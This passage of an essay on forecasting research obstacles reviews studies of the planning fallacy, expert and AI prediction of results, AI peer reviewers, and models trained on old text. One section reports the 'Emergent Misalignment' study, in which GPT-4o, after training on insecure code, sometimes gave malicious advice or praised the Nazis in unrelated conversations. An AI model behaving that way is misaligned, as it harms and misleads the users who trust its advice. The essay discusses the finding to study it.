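| | Adding phonetic characters (slow) | 12.7 minutes |
| Getting ready for a date after a jog | None | 58 minutes |
| | Taking off jogging clothes (early) | 74 minutes |
| | Putting on the chosen clothes (late) | 49 minutes |

Mentioning a quick step made the whole task seem shorter. In the second task, Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that an early step led people to imagine everything after it, whereas a late step made most of the work feel already done. Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway, such as taking a shower, had no significant effect. People may therefore give the same time estimate for a research plan that spells out "collect the data, train the model, write the paper" as for one that doesn't, and listing quick chores might even lower their estimate.

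The participants were undergraduates estimating imaginary tasks, so we can't tell from the experiments which estimates were accurate. Some differences in the table are also unreliable. In the formatting task, the quick step lowered estimates significantly, but estimates with the slow step did not differ significantly from those with no step.

At least one study has failed to reproduce the original benefit. Huang (2021) had online workers unpack a to-do list and found no significant reduction in the planning fallacy. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty came from chance (aleatory uncertainty) rather than from missing knowledge. If that holds up, unpacking may do little for research plans, because uncertainty about whether a method has a hidden flaw comes mostly from missing knowledge. But the poster's experiments didn't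 measure how long anything actually took.

### Longer lists and better estimates

The clearest evidence on accuracy comes from studies of how well people predict their spending. In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict their spending and later report what they had spent. Some listed the expenses they expected before making their prediction.

| Prediction for | Without a list: predicted | Actual | With a list: predicted | Actual |
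|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week, first study | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 |
| A week, later study | $112 | $150 | $179 | $180 |
| A weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 |
| A holiday | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 |
| An event of their choice | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 |

Making a list increased people's predictions whether or not they were too low. For a whole week, people who made no list predicted too little, and making one almost exactly corrected the error. For weekends, holidays and single events, predictions made without a list were much more accurate, and making a list pushed them too high.

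The lists were inaccurate. In the first study, people expected to buy 3.8 things on average and bought 3.6, but only 1.8 of these matched. About half the listed items were false alarms, and about half the purchases were missing from the list. The average total still came out right because the two kinds of error roughly cancelled. A list of research obstacles could similarly correct the estimate of how long a project will take, even if it contains the wrong problems. That would help a funder who only needs to know when the project will end, but not a team deciding what to work on first.

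Planners can also correct the total without a list. The planning fallacy arises partly because people imagine how the current task will unfold, which psychologists call the inside view, and neglect how long similar tasks took, the outside view. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a failure probability for a new dam. The engineers could have started from that figure without listing any causes. A research group whose last few plans took 50% longer than expected can add 50% to its estimate for the next one, if the projects are similar.

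### A timeline with one uncertain step

Suppose a plan has four steps of six months each, or 24 months in all. A reviewer points out a subproblem that the group has a 40% chance of running into, and that would take another 24 months to solve. There are now two possible totals:

- 24 months, with a probability of 60%
- 48 months, with a probability of 40%

The mean duration is 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 48 = 33.6 months, but the most likely duration is still 24. If the group plans around the most likely duration, its plan stays the same even though the warning added nearly ten months to the mean. A funder who wants to be 80% sure that the money will last has to budget for 48 months. The project will take either 24 or 48 months, so the mean is mainly useful for comparing plans or for budgeting across many of them.

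If there is a second, independent subproblem with the same probability and length, the group has a 36% chance of meeting neither, a 48% chance of meeting exactly one and a 16% chance of meeting both. The most likely total rises to 48 months and the mean to 43.2. Small risks add up in the same way. With ten independent subproblems, each with a 10% chance of adding 24 months, the group is more likely to meet exactly one (39%) than none (35%), although it could reasonably dismiss any one of them.

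If the reviewer names the subproblem but gives neither number, the group can't do any of this. The addition to the mean is the probability multiplied by the length:

| Chance of meeting the subproblem | If it takes 3 months | If it takes 12 months | If it takes 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15 months | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 40% | 1.2 months | 4.8 months | 9.6 months |
| 80% | 2.4 months | 9.6 months | 19.2 months |

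The same warning could thus mean a delay of less than a week or more than a year and a half. A group that has no numbers to enter will usually leave the timeline unchanged, which amounts to entering a delay of zero. Olah's team had no such numbers for polysemantic neurons in 2020. Yudkowsky's guess that his objections to Christiano's plan would add about two years was rough, but someone could have put it in a schedule.

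The group can also use both numbers to compare ways of responding. It could hire a second team to start on the subproblem on the first day, if that work doesn't depend on the earlier steps. The project would then take 24 months whether or not the subproblem came up, which saves an average of 9.6 months. However, there is a 60% chance that the second team's two years of work would be unnecessary. Few groups would pay for a second team if the chance of meeting the subproblem were 5%, but most would at least consider it at 80%.

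The reviewer's numbers will be uncertain too, probably more than the reviewer thinks. In experiments that Slovic and colleagues review, when people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained an unknown quantity, the true value fell outside it 20–50% of the time. In one study, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have an even chance of containing the answer, and none of the ranges did. In the example, if the subproblem could take anywhere from 12 to 48 months, the mean for the whole plan lies between 28.8 and 43.2 months. Even the low end is almost five months longer than the original schedule.

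## How well people and AI models predict research results

A reviewer has to predict what research will find in order to estimate how likely a subproblem is and how long it will take. Casper recorded his forecasts before Anthropic's 2024 paper appeared, which rules out hindsight bias, but he was one person making ten predictions. Larger studies have tested hundreds of experts and several AI models. Most gave forecasters a described result to judge or two ideas to compare, whereas someone reviewing a plan may need to think of an obstacle that nobody has listed.

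### Forecasts of a simple experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how well academics could forecast people's effort at a dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers, in 18 groups, alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. The groups' instructions differed in essentially one paragraph. Some offered a bonus, such as 10 cents per 100 points, and others used a non-financial motive, such as comparison with peers. The economists showed academics the results for three groups and asked them to forecast the other 15. The economists didn't look at the full results until the forecasts were in.

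Across the 15 groups, the average forecast of the 208 academics who answered had a correlation of 0.77 with the results. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, and averaging just five people already helped a great deal. Suppose each forecaster's error is a shared bias *B* plus an independent error that typically has size σ. The expected squared error of the average of *n* forecasts is then

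*B*² + σ²/*n*.

With *B* = 1 and σ = 2, this is 5 for one person, 1.8 for five people and about 1.02 for 208. Averaging removes the independent errors but leaves the shared bias, so it can't help if everyone in a field overlooks the same thing.

Citations, academic rank and experience with the topic didn't make forecasts more accurate. In a 2017 draft, DellaVigna and Pope reported that full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Students and online workers were worse than academics at guessing the scores but just as good at ranking the groups. Checking people's accuracy on some of the questions was a better way to find good forecasters. The best fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, chosen this way, beat the academics by 15% on the remaining questions. A research group could test its reviewers on a few experiments with known but unpublished results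 before relying on their forecasts.

These forecasters had an easier job than someone reviewing a research plan. They knew what the experiment would measure, had three results to start from, and were predicting familiar reactions to money and social pressure. The results were also stable. Chicago Booth describes later work in which the same two economists got similar results with volunteers from different demographics and with a coding exercise in place of the key-pressing.

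### An alignment result that people didn't expect

In 2025, "Emergent Misalignment" reported that training a language model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers mainly studied OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training on answers that contained security holes the user hadn't asked for, it sometimes gave malicious advice or praised the Nazis. Owain Evans, who worked on the paper, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*) that the team had run "a little survey" without revealing that it already had a surprising result. The people surveyed did not expect the result, and Evans knew of no theory that had predicted it.

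The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* mentions a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the result. This is probably the same survey Evans described, so the two accounts confirm that it took place but should count as one test. Evans didn't give the number of people surveyed or the wording of the questions, so it is unclear whether the experts thought the result nearly impossible or just less likely than not.

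The result also depends on details that a short survey question would probably leave out. Evans said that weaker models showed much less of the effect on the same data, and that it mostly disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reported misalignment from narrow training, but found it sensitive to minor properties of the data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The experts were still wrong about whether the effect could occur. A forecast of how often it occurs, and in which models, would have been harder to make and to score.

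### Ratings before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) comes closest to testing the review of research plans. The study used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by researchers and 24 by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts had already rated the written ideas on a scale from 1 to 10. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent about 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts rated the results on the same scale, without knowing who or what had produced the idea.

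| Rating | Human ideas: before | After | AI ideas: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The average overall rating fell by 0.6 points for human ideas, 2.0 for AI ideas, and about 1.4 across all 43. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers had rated the AI ideas higher on every measure. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher, but with so few projects the differences could be due to chance. The larger fall for the AI ideas was statistically significant on every measure.

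The average effectiveness rating of the human ideas stayed almost the same, but reviewers could still have misjudged individual ideas, because a two-point rise for one idea cancels a two-point fall for another. The correlation between an idea's ratings before and after the work was usually weak, and for excitement about AI ideas it was moderately negative. The first ratings were therefore a poor guide to which ideas a group should try first.

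Si and colleagues also compared the reviewers' comments. Reviewers who read only the proposals often assumed that the method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did. They almost entirely overlooked the weaknesses that reviewers raised after seeing results: missing comparisons, unusual measures of success, high computing costs and methods that worked only in narrow settings. One executed project, for example, did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

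Sparse autoencoders had the same kind of problem in 2025, when simple probes and prompts outperformed them. Reviewers could have asked about a missing comparison before either project began, since they can spot the omission by reading the plan. But the reviewers of the 43 ideas rarely mentioned missing comparisons, even though they were experts in the field. Adding a question to the review form about which simple method the new one has to beat might correct this with little effort.

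Some of the fall has other causes. Different people gave the two sets of ratings, and the second set partly reflects how well each project was carried out. In six projects, researchers also used an automatic evaluation instead of a costly one with human raters, though leaving these projects out didn't change the conclusions. All the ideas were meant to take less than three months to carry out, so the study can't show how well experts judge plans that last for years.

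### Choosing the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower task: predicting, from descriptions of two methods with the same goal, such as two jailbreaks, which one does better on a set of standard tests. They collected 6,000 pairs from older papers for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea from after 1 June 2024, when the training data of their main model, GPT-4.1, ended. The system could look up only papers from before that date.

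| Forecaster | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without special training | 1,585 pairs | about 52% |
| GPT-4.1 trained on older results, with paper search | 1,585 pairs | 77% |
| The same trained system | 45 pairs on language processing | 64.4% |
| Majority of five experts | The same 45 pairs | 48.9% |
| The expert who did best on each topic | The same 45 pairs | 60.0% |
| The same trained system | 33 pairs with an unpublished idea | 63.6% |

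The experts' majority vote was no more accurate than a coin toss. Their votes also suggest that they had little information in common. Experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had voted by tossing coins, since each person's vote counts towards the majority. The 25 experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction and might have done better with more time.

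The trained system got 29 of the 45 pairs right and the experts got 22, but the difference could be partly luck. The system also got 21 of 33 right when each pair matched an unpublished idea with an established method. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. These ideas came from the same project as those of Si and colleagues. If most of them did worse than the established methods, always picking the established method might have scored as well. The evidence from the 1,585 published pairs is much stronger, though papers tend to report methods that worked.

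Wen and colleagues described untrained models as no better than guessing, but their scoring rule may hide some skill. They asked about each pair twice, swapping the order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guesses at random each time would score only 25% under this rule. One that is consistent on 65% of pairs, and right on 80% of those, would score 52%. An untrained model could have some skill at comparing the ideas but be too sensitive to their order.

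The trained system can rank methods but doesn't name their weaknesses. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) had more success training a model to explain its choices. Their small model scored 77.1% when it only picked a winner and 71.4% when it also gave an explanation, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But their main test used ideas from the same years as the training data, so it wasn't strictly a forecast. They also rewarded the model for picking the winner, which it could do even if its explanation was wrong.

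If somebody had asked such a system in 2023 to compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes, it might have favoured the probes. That would have been a useful warning, but the person would first have had to think of the comparison. The system also couldn't have described feature absorption.

### Recognising an answer and thinking of one

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models could reason about and forecast the same scientific advances. They turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into several kinds of question. The table gives GPT-5.4's results on advances that came after its training data ended.

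| Question | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four approaches will achieve this? | 79.2% correct | 25% |
| Will anyone achieve this by a given date? | 49.1% correct | 50% |
| Propose an approach that would achieve this | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| When will it appear? | 9.5 months too late on average | – |

In one advance, from December 2025, a type of compound prolonged the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 predicted that nobody would achieve this by then, chose the wrong approach from the four listed, and gave November 2029 as the likely date.

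The proposals were usually plausible, but on average they did not closely resemble the approach that worked. Wu and colleagues had a language model score the resemblance out of 10, and the average rose only from 2.2 for GPT-4o to 3.3 for GPT-5.4, even though the proposals became much more detailed and original. A newer model's list of risks may likewise be longer and more detailed without being more accurate.

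The two scores aren't on the same scale, and a field may have several good approaches, only one of which was published first. Choosing from four options is also much easier because the right one is always listed. Still, the gap suggests that a model can recognise the answer much more often than it can produce it. The study was about solutions rather than obstacles, but a reviewer who picks superposition from a list of four possible problems has also done much less than one who thinks of it unprompted.

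The late predicted dates are weak evidence that models are too pessimistic about timing, because the collection includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster allows for the chance that an advance will take much longer or never happen, so their dates will look too late when judged only against advances that did happen. Research plans usually underestimate how long work will take, so these results are not a good reason to shorten a schedule.

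### AI reviewers of plans and papers

*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether AI models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. GPT-5.4 approved 77 of 100 sound proposals. After the researchers planted a severe mismatch in each proposal's method, it approved only one. Its approvals evidently depended on the methods, but it still approved too many proposals with the subtler flaws that people introduce by accident.

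With a harsher prompt, the models rejected an average of 63.8% of the sound proposals, and GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all of those whose papers had later won special recognition at conferences. Even the milder prompt produces many false alarms. If ten plans in 100 have a severe flaw, a reviewer with GPT-5.4's record under the milder prompt would reject all ten, but also about 21 of the 90 sound plans, so about two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes.

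The labels in *SoundnessBench* come from human reviewers' opinions, so a "hit" means that a model's verdict matched the reviewers', not that it correctly predicted what happened when somebody tried the plan. Some apparent false alarms may be real flaws that the reviewers missed.

Other tests use finished papers, which give a reviewer results to examine. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A subproblem missing from a research plan is also an omission, and the plan has no original version that includes it. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems might also have raised hundreds of wrong objections.

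*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) counted the false objections that AI reviewers raised to papers without planted errors. For most systems, a panel judged fewer than one objection in ten to be clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the strongest systems, 30% of these were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers. This matters for problems like the shrinkage in sparse autoencoders, which a reviewer could have derived from the formula for their loss. An AI reviewer might well have pointed it out in 2023 along with several false objections, and the team would have had to check them all.

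AI reviewers sometimes notice things that others miss. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature journals. One scientist praised GPT-5.2 for raising an important point that no other reviewer had raised, which was that the paper under review had changed its definition of an event from one period to another. That inconsistency was visible in the text, but an obstacle that appears only when people carry out a plan may not be visible in the plan.

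*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of audits for hidden failures in research by AI systems. The audits were right 53.7% of the time when they used only the manuscript, and 81.5% when they also used records of how the work was done. Someone reviewing a plan has neither results nor records to work from. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) suggests that models may also have a poor idea of what failure looks like, because over 85% of results in the literature they learn from are positive. Nobody has tested this yet.

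### Models that have read nothing after a certain date

Researchers could test whether obfuscated arguments were foreseeable by using a language model trained only on text from before 2018. They would describe the goal of AI debate to the model and ask how the method might fail. If it described an obfuscated argument, the answer could not be due to hindsight. A similar experiment on superposition, using models whose training data ended in 2012, 2016 and 2019, could show roughly when superposition became predictable.

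Some models have already been trained only on historical text. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text up to about 1930. Its makers propose testing whether it can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the machines Alan Turing described in 1936. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test of whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could discover general relativity. According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026), the project "Machina Mirabilis" recently attempted this test.

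*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to forget what happened later doesn't reliably remove that knowledge, especially when it is only indirectly related to the question. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites research in which models told to ignore their later knowledge still fell 52% short of real ignorance. A model that has read about superposition may therefore list "neurons with several meanings" first and sincerely present it as a guess.

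To keep information from after a cutoff date out of a model, researchers have to control every stage of its training. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes models trained only on documents with a verifiable date before the cutoff. This restriction covers both the general text from which a model learns language and the examples that later teach it to follow instructions. If a current model writes those examples, they can contain information from after the cutoff.

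A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date can still pick up later knowledge. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933. For a test on superposition, most of the training data would come from the web, where a forum post from 2019 may include comments from 2023.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks for leaks. The first measures how well the model predicts descriptions of dated events, and its predictions should get worse around the cutoff. The second is a set of questions about 2,344 events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. A weak model may fail the questions about later events because it learned about few events of any date, so failure counts as evidence against a leak only if the model does well on earlier events.

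A model whose training data doesn't contain the answer can still get it from the prompt. The question "Could one neuron represent several features?" reveals superposition, and so would the text of *Zoom In*. The prompt should contain only the goal and the planned steps. Researchers would also need to limit the number of attempts and decide beforehand what counts as naming the obstacle, since "neurons may be hard to interpret" is too vague. If a model names superposition in only one out of 100 lists of obstacles, researchers who ask for 300 lists have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would have to report all 300 lists, including the false alarms.

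A model's failure to predict an obstacle would be harder to interpret than a success, because the obstacle might have been unforeseeable or the model might be poor at research. *InquiTree* (2026) found that AI research agents did worse on papers published after their training data ended, so a current model probably does better on old problems than it would on new ones. One control would be to include plans whose obstacles people are known to have predicted at the time. If the model misses those as well, its failure to predict superposition is only weak evidence that nobody could have foreseen it.

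Nobody appears to have run this test on superposition or AI debate, and both would require training a new model on old text. Testing sparse autoencoders would cost much less because researchers could use an existing model. GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, about three months before the paper on absorption and eight months before the large comparison with linear probes. A researcher could give it the plans of late 2023, without web access, and count how many of its lists of likely obstacles mention the problem reported in either paper. Wen and colleagues found that this model predicts results poorly without special training, so the known-obstacle control would be essential.
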